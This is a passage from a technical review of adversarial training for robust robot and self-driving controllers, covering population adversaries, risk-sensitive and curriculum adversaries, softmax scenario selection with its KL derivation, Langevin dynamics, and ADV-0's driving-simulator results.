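- In Synthetic Self Play, each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random sensor noise, drawn with equal probability.
- In Self-Play, both sides trained at the same time.

Self-Play levelled off with the adversary dominating the controller. Arms Race and Synthetic Self Play never levelled off, and Quick and colleagues think all three methods would probably never converge. The sixth Arms Race controller could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise, and the ninth could no longer work with accurate sensors. Performance with accurate sensors was lowest at the fourth iteration and recovered after the sixth. Synthetic Self Play kept the old adversaries, which helped for a time. It had the best results with accurate sensors in nearly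 every iteration, but after the eighth it also lost the ability to work with them.

Yet the Arms Race, the closest of the three to hard selection, also produced the best single controller. Its seventh controller still gained 7.9 per cent in power under the worst attack in the final comparison, while a controller trained on random noise lost 39 per cent. Training can produce a good controller without settling on it, and a designer who saves and tests every version may find it. This is partly luck, since the walking robot's training cycle never produces careful walking. The selection also makes the seventh controller look better than it is, because Quick and colleagues chose it for its high average against the adversaries in the study, over five wind conditions. They warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

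The study includes a rule-based controller that calculates the best angles from a simulation. Without relying on training, its design prevents false readings from pushing the power below that of a farm without steering. Several adversaries cancelled almost all of the controller's gains, but none could push the power below that level.

### Overfitting to one attack

Training can also converge on a controller that handles only one attack. If the adversary in the wind example got stuck on a north wind, the controller would keep leaning north and score 10. Careful walking is the best response only if both winds occur often enough. If a fraction q of episodes have a north wind, leaning north averages 10q, which is less than careful walking's 6 only if q is below 0.6. Leaning south averages 10(1 − q), which is less than 6 only if q is above 0.4, so q has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

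The adversary therefore needs a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over attacks. Allowing both sides to mix gives the general form of the max-min problem:

max over p of [ min over q of the average of J(π, s), with π drawn from p and s from q ]

In the wind example, careful walking and an even mixture of winds form an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing. There is no equilibrium if each side must pick a single option. The controller then gets 10 when the adversary commits first and 6 when the controller commits first.

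A single learned adversary cannot represent this mixture in its usual form. Without randomness, it always produces the same force in the same state, so the controller never learns that the wind might have come from the other side. Standard networks add random noise to their output, but the noise is new at every time step. If the wind were equally likely to blow at full strength from either side at each of 200 steps, its average over the episode would typically be only about 7 per cent of full strength, so the robot would never practise against a steady wind.

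One random number drawn at the start of each episode would be enough to set the direction for that episode. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes such a number in its definition of an attacker. Vinitsky and colleagues instead used several adversaries, in a method called Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP). The adversaries start from different random parameters. The program picks one with equal probability for each episode and trains each adversary only on the episodes it took part in. The training doesn't reward the adversaries for being different, but if the controller becomes too specialised against some of them, the others can gain by attacking in another way.

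In the wind example, two adversaries pushing from opposite sides would produce exactly the even mixture. With three, the closest split is two to one, and leaning against the majority would average 6.7, slightly more than walking carefully. A small population only approximates a mixed strategy, and nothing keeps its members in the right proportions.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested controllers against adversaries from other training runs. Controllers trained against a single adversary had failed this test, but those trained against three did about as well against other runs' adversaries as against their own. The reported score averages over the three adversaries in each run, so it could conceal one dangerous adversary if the other two were weak. All three might also have been weaker than an adversary trained alone, since each had only a third of the practice.

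A second set of tests, which changed the physics and used no adversary, helps rule out that explanation. The first row for each robot below gives the average return over a range of body masses and overall friction levels. The second row covers eight new conditions in which some body parts had high friction and others low. Ant is a four-legged robot. Every figure is an average over ten training runs.

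| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, mixed friction | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-Cheetah, mixed friction | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
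| Ant, mixed friction | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary made almost no difference in the mass and friction tests and slightly lowered the return on two of the three robots. Three adversaries beat one in every row, but the gain was large only on Hopper and was about 1 or 2 per cent on Ant. On Half-Cheetah, the spread between runs was often as large as the gain. In one of the mixed-friction conditions, for example, five adversaries gave 6,880 ± 1,090 and one gave 5,980 ± 290.

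Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant and worst on Half-Cheetah, where it did well only at low friction. It had an advantage in the mass and friction tests because it trained on exactly those ranges. Across the eight mixed-friction conditions on Hopper, its average was almost equal to that of controllers trained with three adversaries, but its scores varied much less. It scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight, while the controllers trained with three adversaries scored about 2,100 to 2,200 in five and only about 600 in the other three. Anyone who cared about the worst of those conditions would therefore choose domain randomisation.

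Adding adversaries helped only up to a point. Vinitsky and colleagues tried as many as eleven on Hopper before running out of memory, and the mixed-friction return rose until there were three adversaries, then generally declined. They kept the total amount of practice constant, so each adversary had about 9,000 time steps per update when there were eleven, compared with 33,000 when there were three. They suggest that the controller then learns to exploit undertrained adversaries, but did not establish this. *DiffFP* (2025) describes both diminishing returns and undertrained members as general problems of population methods. Vinitsky and colleagues also do not claim to know why RAP works. The population may approximate a mixed strategy, or training several adversaries may make it more likely that one turns out strong.

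The second possibility matters because adversaries are often weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, notes that training an attacker to minimise the controller's return doesn't ensure that its attacks keep improving, and that a controller facing a weak attacker overfits to it. The attacker in this study earns a separate reward for making the robot fail in unsafe ways.

### An adversary too strong to learn from

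Hard selection can also pick scenarios from which the controller can't learn. Suppose the pool in the motorway example includes a scenario where a car swerves in half a metre ahead and stops dead. The controlled car crashes at once whatever it does, for a return of about −50. The bold driver gets a higher return, −44, in the ordinary wet cut-in, which a cautious driver survives. Hard selection therefore trains on the unavoidable crash. Since every action leads to the same return, the gradient is zero and the controller doesn't change, so the same scenario is the worst again in the next round.

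When always training on the worst case fails, the score starts low and stays there. With cycling, the score swings back and forth, and with overfitting, a high score collapses when the adversary changes. Pinto and colleagues noted in 2017 that very large forces made learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary could always stop the robot from doing its task. They limited the force to prevent this, but the designer has to set the limit by hand.

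An adversary within its limits can still keep knocking over a robot that has barely learned to stand. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* shows this for a simulated walker, whose training under RARL-style attacks consisted largely of states with a low torso and almost no forward speed. The proposed method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward from −r to

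−(r + R)

where r is the controller's reward and R measures how close the robot is to failing, for example by how far its torso has dropped below a set height. The adversary now loses reward when the robot is already in trouble, so it has a reason to attack while the robot is steady. Easing off in risky states gave higher returns and less variation between runs than ignoring risk. Pressing harder in those states gave the worst results.

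The walker trained with RACER scored 300 against fresh adversaries, compared with 258 for the one trained with RARL. The spread between runs was about 50 for each method. RACER also changes how the controller estimates future rewards, so the gain can't be attributed to the gentler adversary alone.

Another approach starts with a weak adversary and gradually strengthens it. *UACER* (2025) describes such curricula as a way to stabilise training, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) proposes one called QARL. In RACER's comparison against fresh adversaries, a hand-designed curriculum scored lower than plain RARL on all four tasks, and QARL scored slightly higher on two and slightly lower on two. Weakening the adversary for a whole stage of training may also remove attacks the controller could have learned from. Later methods instead judge each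 scenario by whether the controller can learn from it.

### Lost performance in ordinary conditions

The max-min objective would cause some loss of ordinary performance even if training worked perfectly. The cautious motorway driver gives up 6 points on an empty road to be safe in the wet cut-in. A robot that faced a north wind more than 60 per cent of the time would score higher on average by leaning north than by walking carefully.

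Forgetting is different because the controller loses a skill without gaining any protection. The ninth Arms Race controller failed with accurate sensors, which wasn't necessary for resisting false ones. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues' runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Mixing ordinary episodes into the training can reduce forgetting, but it can't remove the loss in performance that comes from the worst-case objective itself.

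Liu and colleagues give evidence that controllers trained for the worst case often perform well below what is possible, both with and without an attack. In their experiments, the attacker alters what the robot observes. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, three methods that prepare for the worst attack scored between 3,842 and 4,178 with no attack, and at most 2,722 under the strongest one. Liu and colleagues instead trained a set of five controllers that do well against different attackers, and let the robot learn from its returns which one to use. This approach scored 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest. On Hopper, the difference without an attack was small, with their approach scoring 3,652 and the best of the other methods 3,616.

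Part of that gain comes from letting the robot adapt after training. It may need several hundred episodes to find the best of its five controllers. That is reasonable for a machine that repeats a task all day, but it doesn't help a car that meets a reckless driver once.

A designer can also put a limit on the loss directly. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains a driving planner against adversarial traffic, adds a penalty whenever the planner's score in an ordinary scene falls too far below that of the original planner:

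penalty = (J_original − ε − J_new)² if J_new < J_original − ε, and 0 otherwise

If the original planner scores 52 and the tolerance ε is 2, the new planner gets no penalty for scoring 50 or higher and a penalty of 9 for scoring 47. The paper also proves a limit on how much the ordinary score can change if the new planner's behaviour stays within a set distance of the original's. Staying that close also limits how much the new planner can improve in dangerous scenes.

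## Softmax selection and its temperature

Softmax selection draws candidate k with probability proportional to exp(−J_k/τ), where J_k is the candidate's return and τ is the temperature. A candidate is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose return is higher by τ. The exponential form is the solution to a specific optimization problem, in which the adversary seeks low returns but is penalized for departing from ordinary scenarios.

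### Deriving the rule

Let p be the prior, a probability model of ordinary scenarios, and let q be the distribution from which the adversary draws. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q departs from p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_k log(q_k/p_k)

It is zero when the two are equal and grows as q puts weight on scenarios that are rare under p. If q includes a scenario that has zero probability under p, the divergence is infinite. The adversary chooses q to maximise expected severity minus τ times the divergence:

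Σ q_k(−J_k) − τ KL(q‖p)

To find the best q, define

q*_k = p_k exp(−J_k/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ p_k exp(−J_k/τ)

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives −J_k = τ log(q*_k/p_k) + τ log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

τ log Z − τ KL(q‖q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals q*. The adversary's best choice is therefore q*, a Gibbs distribution.

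ADV-0 derives the same formula from a limit on the KL divergence, which Lagrange multipliers convert into a penalty with weight τ. Its adversary initially maximises the log-probability of a critical event, meaning a return below some threshold. A hard threshold gives almost no gradient to learn from, so *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* replaces that log-probability with the negative return. This replacement is a modelling choice, and the optimality proof applies only to the resulting problem.

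### The soft minimum

The adversary's best achievable score is τ log Z. Seen from the controller's side, with the sign reversed, it is

F = −τ log E_p[exp(−J/τ)]

where E_p means the average over scenarios drawn from p. F is a soft minimum of the returns. When τ is small, the lowest return dominates the average, and F is close to J_min + τ log(1/p_min), where p_min is the prior probability of the worst scenario. As τ goes to zero, this becomes the plain minimum. When τ is large, F is close to the mean return minus the variance divided by 2τ, and it approaches the mean as τ grows. The temperature therefore moves the objective continuously from max-min to domain randomisation.

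In the motorway example, suppose a wet cut-in occurs in 1 per cent of draws from p. The bold driver scores −44 in a wet cut-in and 60 otherwise, while the cautious driver scores 45 and 54. The bold driver has the higher soft minimum when τ is above about 34.5, and the cautious driver does when τ is below it. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a rare disaster count more against good ordinary performance.

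Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, relate this formula to the entropic risk measure, which is the soft minimum with its sign reversed. For sequential decisions, they prove that a controller facing an adversary penalised by KL divergence has the same value as a controller that faces no adversary but penalises risk at every step. A designer can therefore interpret a low τ as a weak penalty on the adversary or as a strong aversion to risk.

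Training on draws from q* follows the gradient of F. Differentiating the formula for F with respect to the controller's parameters gives

gradient of F = Σ q*_k × gradient of J_k

because the factor −τ in front cancels the −1/τ that comes out of the exponential. If the program draws one candidate from q* and raises the controller's return on it, the average update is a step uphill on F. The probabilities q* also depend on the controller, but the gradient needs no extra term for this. Since q* is already the adversary's best choice, a small change in it has no first-order effect on F.

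The result holds only while the probabilities are up to date. If the controller trains for a long time on draws from an old q*, it maximises a fixed weighted average, whose solution may differ from that of the soft minimum.

### Why the prior disappears from the formula

ADV-0's selection rule has no p in it. Over a pool of K candidates, the probabilities are

q_k = exp(−J_k/τ) / [exp(−J_1/τ) + … + exp(−J_K/τ)]

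This is correct if the candidates are random draws from p. A scenario twice as probable under p then appears twice as often in the pool on average, so multiplying by p would count plausibility twice. As K grows, the distribution of the selected scenarios approaches q*.

The approximation can be poor with a small pool. In the motorway example, 72.5 per cent of pools of 32 candidates contain no wet cut-in. In such a pool, the bold driver earns 60 in every candidate, so its soft minimum is 60 at any temperature.

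ADV-0 departs from the derivation in two ways. DenseTNT lists 32 separate paths, and ADV-0's settings include a type of filter that removes paths too similar to a more probable one. In such a list, a path with probability 0.10 and one with probability 0.001 each appear once. Leaving out the path's probability, p, then treats them as equally plausible, whereas CAT's score keeps p as a factor.

The other departure comes from retraining the traffic model to generate damaging paths more often. If retraining succeeded completely, the model would generate paths in proportion to p·exp(−J/τ). Softmax selection at the same temperature would then apply the exponential again and draw from p·exp(−2J/τ), which is equivalent to halving the temperature. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* acknowledges that its selection step is not an exact draw from the derived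 distribution, because the pool comes from the retrained model.

### Five scenarios at three temperatures

Suppose a pool contains five scenarios drawn from the prior, with returns of 0.10 (A), 0.15 (B), 0.20 (C), 0.60 (D) and 0.90 (E). A and B are the same kind of crash, for example two cut-ins that differ by half a metre, and C is a different kind.

The effective number of scenarios is the exponential of the entropy, −Σ q_k log q_k, where q_k is the probability of picking scenario k. With five scenarios, it is 5 if all are equally likely and 1 if the program always picks the same one. If the N candidates in a pool have equal weight before the adversary reweights them, the effective number is N·exp(−KL), so the adversary's KL penalty also penalizes reducing this number.

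| τ | A | B | C | D | E | Effective number | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | about 0 | about 0 | 1.04 | 0.116 |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 30.6% | 18.6% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 2.8 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 21.2% | 20.9% | 20.7% | 19.1% | 18.0% | 4.99 | 0.380 |

At a temperature of 0.01, softmax selection is almost the same as hard selection. At 0.1, training concentrates on the three severe scenarios and nearly ignores the two mild ones. At 5, selection is almost uniform, and the soft minimum is close to the mean return of 0.39.

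The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the returns. If the designer multiplied the reward by 100, the five returns would be 10, 15, 20, 60 and 90. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax would then select A essentially every time, and the designer would need a temperature of 10 to restore the middle row of the table.

ADV-0's published sampling temperature of 0.1 is hard to interpret because the paper mentions no rescaling of returns before the softmax. Its reward gives about one point per metre of progress and subtracts 10 for a crash. If the softmax used the raw return estimates, a candidate with a return one point lower than another's would be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. Even at a temperature of 5, which the paper likens to domain randomisation, a candidate with a return 20 points lower would be 55 times as likely. Another team therefore could not safely copy the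 value of 0.1 to its own simulator.

ADV-0's estimator gives the same score to any two candidates that hit the same stored paths at the same time steps. Softmax selects tied candidates with equal probability at any temperature, so some variety would remain even with raw estimates, though those candidates may well produce much the same collision.

The scale of the returns also changes as the controller learns. If the returns in a typical pool span 50 points early in training and 5 points later, a fixed τ makes selection much sharper at the start than at the end. Dividing the returns by their spread in each pool would keep the sharpness constant, but it would also magnify trivial differences in a pool where every candidate is harmless.

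Softmax also does not account for similarity between scenarios. Of the five scenarios, A and B are the same kind of crash, yet together they receive 81 per cent of the training at τ = 0.1. Counting them as one lowers the effective number from 2.8 scenarios to about 1.7 kinds.

Near-copies make this worse. Suppose the adversary proposes three more versions of A, each with a return of 0.10. The selection becomes less varied, with the share of the first kind of crash rising from 81 to 92 per cent and C's share falling from 19 to 7 per cent, even though the effective number of scenarios rises from 2.8 to 5.7. The soft minimum should give that crash the extra weight if the copies are there because it is common under p, but not if they are there because of how the adversary searches.

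### The wind example with softmax selection

Softmax selection stops the walking robot's cycle only at a very high temperature, if each side still trains until it finds its best response. Take the robot that leans north, earning 10 in a north wind and 0 in a south wind. With an even prior, the adversary now picks the south wind with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−10/τ))

Leaning south would earn 10 times this probability, and careful walking would earn 6. The robot therefore switches to leaning south whenever the probability is above 0.6, which happens when τ is below 10/log 1.5, or about 25. At τ = 5, the south wind has a probability of 0.88 and the cycle continues. Above 25 the robot learns to walk carefully, but the adversary then picks the worse wind less than 60 per cent of the time, so it barely favours severe scenarios.

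The robot fails to find careful walking because it trains for too long on old probabilities, not because the objective favors another gait. Careful walking has the highest soft minimum of the three gaits at every temperature, because it earns 6 in both winds. Leaning averages 5, and the soft minimum is never above the average. To find careful walking, the program would have to update the probabilities after every small change to the controller.

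Softmax does help once the robot walks carefully. Both winds then give the same return, so the adversary picks each half the time, and careful walking remains the best response. Under hard selection, the adversary had to pick one wind, and the robot went back to leaning. At a low temperature, softmax keeps the robot walking carefully only if the return estimates are very accurate. With τ = 0.1, an error of just over 0.04 in the difference between the two estimates raises one wind's probability above 60 per cent and restarts the cycle.

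### ADV-0's convergence theorem

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves that an idealised form of ADV-0's training converges. The proof uses a value function V, which assigns to each state the return the controller can expect from there on. An operator T recalculates all the values at once:

(TV)(s) = max over a of −τ log E_p[exp(−Q(s, a, Y)/τ)]

Q(s, a, Y) = R(s, a) + γ × the average of V at the next state

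Here a is the controller's action in state s, Y is the opponent's path, R is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The experiments use γ = 0.99.

The proof starts with two value functions that differ by at most Δ in every state. Their Q values differ by at most γΔ, and neither the soft minimum nor the maximum over actions can enlarge that difference. Each application of T therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two value functions by at most γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T leaves exactly one value function unchanged, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, the upper bound on the error halves about every 69 applications.

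The paper concludes from this that training converges to the game's unique equilibrium. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, even for the idealised game.

In the proof, the rate of convergence doesn't depend on the temperature. Like softmax selection, an ordinary minimum can't enlarge differences, so the same argument works for hard selection at τ = 0. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect softmax selection to train more stably than hard selection. However, a positive τ gives the adversary a single best response, whereas at τ = 0 several scenarios can tie for the minimum.

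The proof also assumes that, in every round, the adversary reaches its exact optimum and the controller improves exactly in every state. In practice, ADV-0 updates the adversary after every five controller updates, using estimated returns, 32 candidates per scene and neural networks for both the adversary and the controller. The paper lists these approximations and describes its theory as a motivation for the method.

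A similar caution appears in work on language models. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to detect them. They prove that this game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but warn that a single set of network weights may not achieve it and that gradient training may not find it. Their convergence result also needs an update rule that uses both the previous and current gradients, and a penalty on both players, whereas ADV-0 penalises only the adversary.

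The theorem's game also differs from ADV-0's training in its timing. In the formula for T, the adversary chooses a new distribution of paths at every time step, after the controller has chosen its action, whereas in training the opponent gets one path for the whole episode.

This affects the KL penalty, which the theorem includes in the controller's value but ADV-0 leaves out of the controller's reward. If the adversary draws one path at the start of the episode, leaving the penalty out is harmless because the controller's later actions can't change it. In the theorem's game, the penalty accrues at every step. The controller's actions then influence later states and the size of the penalties there, so leaving the penalty out changes the problem.

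### Whether the controller may randomise

An equilibrium of a max-min problem is also called a saddle point. T maximises over single actions, so a saddle point may not exist.

The wind example shows this if we remove careful walking, so that the robot can only lean north or south. Whichever way it leans, the adversary shifts towards the opposite wind, and the robot would then do better leaning the other way. At temperature τ = 5, the robot's best soft minimum is about 2.8 if it commits first. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is an even mixture of winds, and the value is 5. The gap shrinks as τ grows but stays positive at every finite τ.

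T still has a unique fixed point here, but it solves a different game. In their paper on soft robust MDPs, Zhang and colleagues study an adversary that may respond separately to each state and action. They prove that a deterministic controller is then enough to reach the max-min value. This makes T the right operator for an adversary that moves second, but it does not show that the two strategies would be an equilibrium if neither side saw the other's choice. The paper's convergence guarantee for gradient training covers only exact gradients and a finite table of states and actions.

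Allowing the controller to randomise closes the gap. If the robot tosses a coin and the adversary can't see the result, both winds give an average of 5 and neither side gains by changing. An appendix to ADV-0's paper applies Sion's minimax theorem this way, letting the controller choose a distribution over actions. But the operator in the convergence theorem still takes a maximum over single actions. Replacing it with a maximum over distributions would repair the argument, since that can't enlarge differences either.

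A controller may not need to randomise in a particular driving problem. If the robot in the wind game can again choose to walk carefully, the game has a saddle point in which the robot does not randomise, and slowing down may have the same effect on a road. The theorem does not establish that such an action always exists. Whether the controller needs to randomise matters in practice because TD3, one of the six learning algorithms in ADV-0's experiments, trains a controller that always takes the same action in the same state.

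### Sampling adversaries with Langevin dynamics

Softmax selection needs a list of candidates. A learned adversary with thousands of adjustable parameters has no such list, but a program can still draw from an exponential distribution over them by adding noise to gradient descent. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, update the adversary's parameters ω by

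ω ← ω − η × gradient of J + √(2η) × ε × ξ

where η is the step size, ε sets the amount of noise and ξ is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. If the controller stayed fixed and the steps were small, ω would in the long run visit each setting with a frequency proportional to exp(−J/ε²), so ε² corresponds to τ. The controller's parameters follow the same rule in the uphill direction. The aim is to sample from a mixed strategy on each side.

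Noise can also free training from points where ordinary gradient methods stop. Kamalaruban and colleagues give an example in which the controller and the adversary each choose one number, θ and ω, and the return is

J = θ²ω² − θω

At the equilibrium, θ and ω are both zero and the return is zero. But both gradients also vanish wherever θω = 0.5, for example at θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, where the return is −0.25, the best result for the adversary and the worst for the controller. The controller could raise the return to zero by moving to θ = 0 or θ = 2, but its gradient is zero, so a gradient method won't move it. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient methods starting from any point with θω above 0.5 get stuck on this curve, while the noisy method moves off it on average.

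The proven movement is small. With a step size of 0.1 and ε = 1, the average of θω falls from 0.5 to about 0.489 in two steps, while the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.45. The proof covers only those two steps, but in simulations with much less noise, the method eventually left the curve.

The experiments used eight simulated robot tasks in which the adversary controlled a tenth of each action. Controllers trained this way generally performed better when mass and friction changed than controllers trained by ordinary gradient methods. They also learned to balance an inverted pendulum, a task on which an earlier method of the same kind had failed.

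Kamalaruban and colleagues also trained a controller with the same noise but no adversary, and it was about as robust as controllers trained against an adversary with ordinary gradient methods. Some of the benefit may therefore come from noise in the controller's own training, which is unrelated to the choice of scenarios. The program also reduces the noise over time and returns a single controller rather than a mixed strategy.

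### Adversaries of bounded rationality

QARL, the curriculum method from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, applies the softmax rule to individual disturbances. In each state, the adversary picks a push with probability proportional to exp(−J/α), where J is the controller's expected return after that push and α is the adversary's temperature. When α is high, the pushes are random, and when it is near zero, the adversary always picks the most harmful one. Economists call such a player boundedly rational because it makes good choices more often than bad ones, but not every time. When both sides choose this way and each responds to the other's probabilities, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

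QARL starts with a high temperature, α, and lowers it as the controller improves. It keeps a probability distribution over α and moves it towards a distribution with a mean of 0.001. Each update may change the distribution only a little and must keep the controller's expected return above a set threshold. In a hopping task with a threshold of 5, the temperature fell while the controller's return was above 5 and stopped falling or rose when the return was below 5.

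The wind example suggests why this order might help. If τ starts above 25, the robot learns to walk carefully. As τ falls, both winds still give the same return, so the adversary keeps choosing evenly and the robot has no reason to change. Starting with a low τ would lead to the cycle.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* compares QARL with other methods on 15 simulated control tasks. Each figure is the change in return relative to a controller trained with no adversary. The last column shows results when properties such as mass and friction are changed and no adversary is present.

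| Training method | Against a fresh adversary | With changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit raised automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both methods adjust the adversary's difficulty automatically in much the same way. One limits how hard the adversary can push, and the other limits how reliably it picks the worst push. The large difference in results suggests that softening the adversary's choice helps in a way that weakening its force does not. QARL's advantage over RARL is less certain, because the two performed about equally against fresh adversaries in the later tests of RACER.

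QARL uses the softmax to move towards worst-case training, with a temperature that ends close to zero, whereas ADV-0 keeps its temperature fixed to preserve variety throughout. QARL's adversary also makes a new random choice at every time step, so at high temperatures its pushes largely cancel out over an episode. ADV-0 draws one path for the whole episode, so even an unlikely draw gives the controller a complete scenario to train on.

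## What softmax selection achieved in driving simulators

*ADV-0* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines softmax selection with regular retraining of the traffic model that proposes the scenarios, so an overall improvement could come from either. All the experiments ran in MetaDrive, a simulator that can rebuild recorded traffic, with 400 scenes from the Waymo dataset for training and 100 for testing. Each driver sensed its surroundings with 30 simulated laser beams reaching 50 metres, and controlled the steering, throttle and brake.

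The study compares five kinds of training:

- recorded traffic only
- a hand-written rule that bends another car's path across the driver's
- CAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, which always takes its top-scoring candidate
- softmax selection from the original traffic model
- softmax selection with retraining, which is the full ADV-0

Nie and colleagues ran each training method with six learning algorithms and five random seeds, making 150 drivers, and trained every driver for a million time steps. The algorithms were PPO, GRPO, SAC, TD3, and versions of PPO and SAC that also limit safety violations. The adversarial methods all followed the same schedule for how often and how strongly the opponent attacked.

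### Retraining the traffic model

Retraining the traffic model is meant to keep the candidate pool up to date as the controller overcomes its earlier weaknesses. After every five controller updates, the program takes a batch of 32 scenes, pairs opponent paths from the current model as described earlier, and makes the more damaging path in each pair more probable. The two paths must differ by more than 5 points in estimated return and lie more than 2 metres apart.

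The adjustment uses direct preference optimisation, a method from the training of language models. For a damaging path w and a milder path l, it reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))])

G is the probability of a path under the current model, G₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For the previous section's Gibbs distribution with temperature β, the square bracket equals the difference between the two returns, divided by β. The constant Z cancels, so the program doesn't need to compute it.

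At the experiments' setting of β = 0.05, this target is extreme. If two returns differ by 5 points, the bracket should reach 100, which multiplies the odds of the damaging path against the milder one by e¹⁰⁰. The pull towards the damaging path halves only when the bracket reaches 22, by which point the odds have grown by a factor of 3.5 billion. The formula therefore does little to keep the model near its original version, and the very small learning rate probably does more.

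The two filters matter because the return estimates are rough. The trained drivers crashed in 24.0 per cent of test runs with the 5-point margin and 25.5 per cent without it, compared with 25.8 per cent with no retraining. The exact settings are not critical, since a margin of 8 points gave 24.4 per cent and reducing the minimum distance to 1 metre gave 24.6. The choice of what to score matters more, because retraining on pairs built from collisions alone gave a higher crash rate than no retraining.

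An experiment with TD3 tested whether the pairs need updating as the controller changes. One version made its pairs once, against the initial controller, and froze the traffic model after the same amount of retraining as in the version that kept remaking them. Drivers trained on the frozen model crashed in 37.8 per cent of runs, compared with 34.4 per cent for drivers trained only on recorded traffic. When the pairs were remade throughout training, the rate was 25.5 per cent. This is good evidence for keeping the pool up to date, although TD3 is the algorithm that gained most from retraining.

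### Attacks on a driver that does not learn

To measure the attacks alone, Nie and colleagues ran them against drivers that had been trained with PPO on recorded traffic and were no longer learning.

| How the opponent's path was chosen | Collisions | Driver's return |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 16.8% | 51.7 |
| By the original model's own likelihood | 12.5% | 52.1 |
| By CAT | 36.8% | 42.3 |
| By lowest estimated return, original model | 36.3% | 42.0 |
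| By lowest estimated return, retrained model | 40.7% | 39.1 |
| By the hand-written rule | 69.6% | 24.9 |

Choosing by return instead of likelihood raised the collision rate from 12.5 to 36.3 per cent. These attacks used hard selection, with the temperature set to approach zero, so the result supports scoring by return but is not evidence about softmax selection. CAT's score was equally good at finding collisions with the same original model. Retraining raised the collision rate by another 4.4 percentage points.

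The 40.7 per cent collision rate is an average over six traffic models, each retrained against drivers using a different learning algorithm. The models' rates ranged from 39.1 to 42.0 per cent, and the model retrained against PPO had the lowest. The tested driver also used PPO, though it was not the same driver used to retrain that model. The result still suggests that retraining mostly finds attacks that work against many drivers, rather than weaknesses specific to one.

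### Crash rates after training

The next table shows how the trained drivers performed in recorded traffic and against attacks from four generators: the hand-written rule, CAT, ADV-0 with its original traffic model, and SAGE, an earlier generator that balances danger against realism. None of the drivers had trained on SAGE's attacks. The first three columns of figures are crash rates.

| Training | Recorded traffic | SAGE attacks | Average of five tests | Average return | Safety cost |
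|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 38.7 | 0.66 |
| Hand-written rule | 20.1% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 40.1 | 0.65 |
| CAT | 18.3% | 30.7% | 27.9% | 42.3 | 0.61 |
| Softmax selection | 16.7% | 27.0% | 25.8% | 42.7 | 0.61 |
| Softmax selection with retraining | 15.9% | 26.3% | 24.0% | 46.1 | 0.56 |

The hand-written rule produced the most damaging attacks, causing almost twice as many collisions as CAT in the previous test, but drivers trained against it crashed slightly more often than those trained with CAT. The rule's attacks may be too severe to learn from, or too different from those in the tests.

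Adversarial training improved driving in ordinary traffic. On recorded scenes, full ADV-0 reduced the crash rate from 20.9 to 15.9 per cent and raised the average share of the route completed from 69 to 74 per cent. A likely reason is that there are only 400 scenes, and each attack creates a new one from them. Some of the benefit may therefore come from added variety of any kind. A comparison with drivers trained on random draws from the traffic model would show how much, but the main comparison does not include them.

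Replacing CAT with softmax selection lowered the average crash rate by 2.1 points, but it changed three things at once. The score was based on the whole return instead of collisions, it no longer included the path's own probability, and the selection rule drew a candidate at random instead of taking the top one. Testing a version that always took the candidate with the lowest return would have separated the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the score.

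The gain was also mostly limited to the crash rate. The average return rose by only 0.4 points, and the safety cost, which counts violations, stayed the same. Since the drivers crashed less often but the safety cost didn't fall, other violations such as leaving the road probably increased. That is surprising because the method scores scenarios by the whole return in order to catch such failures.

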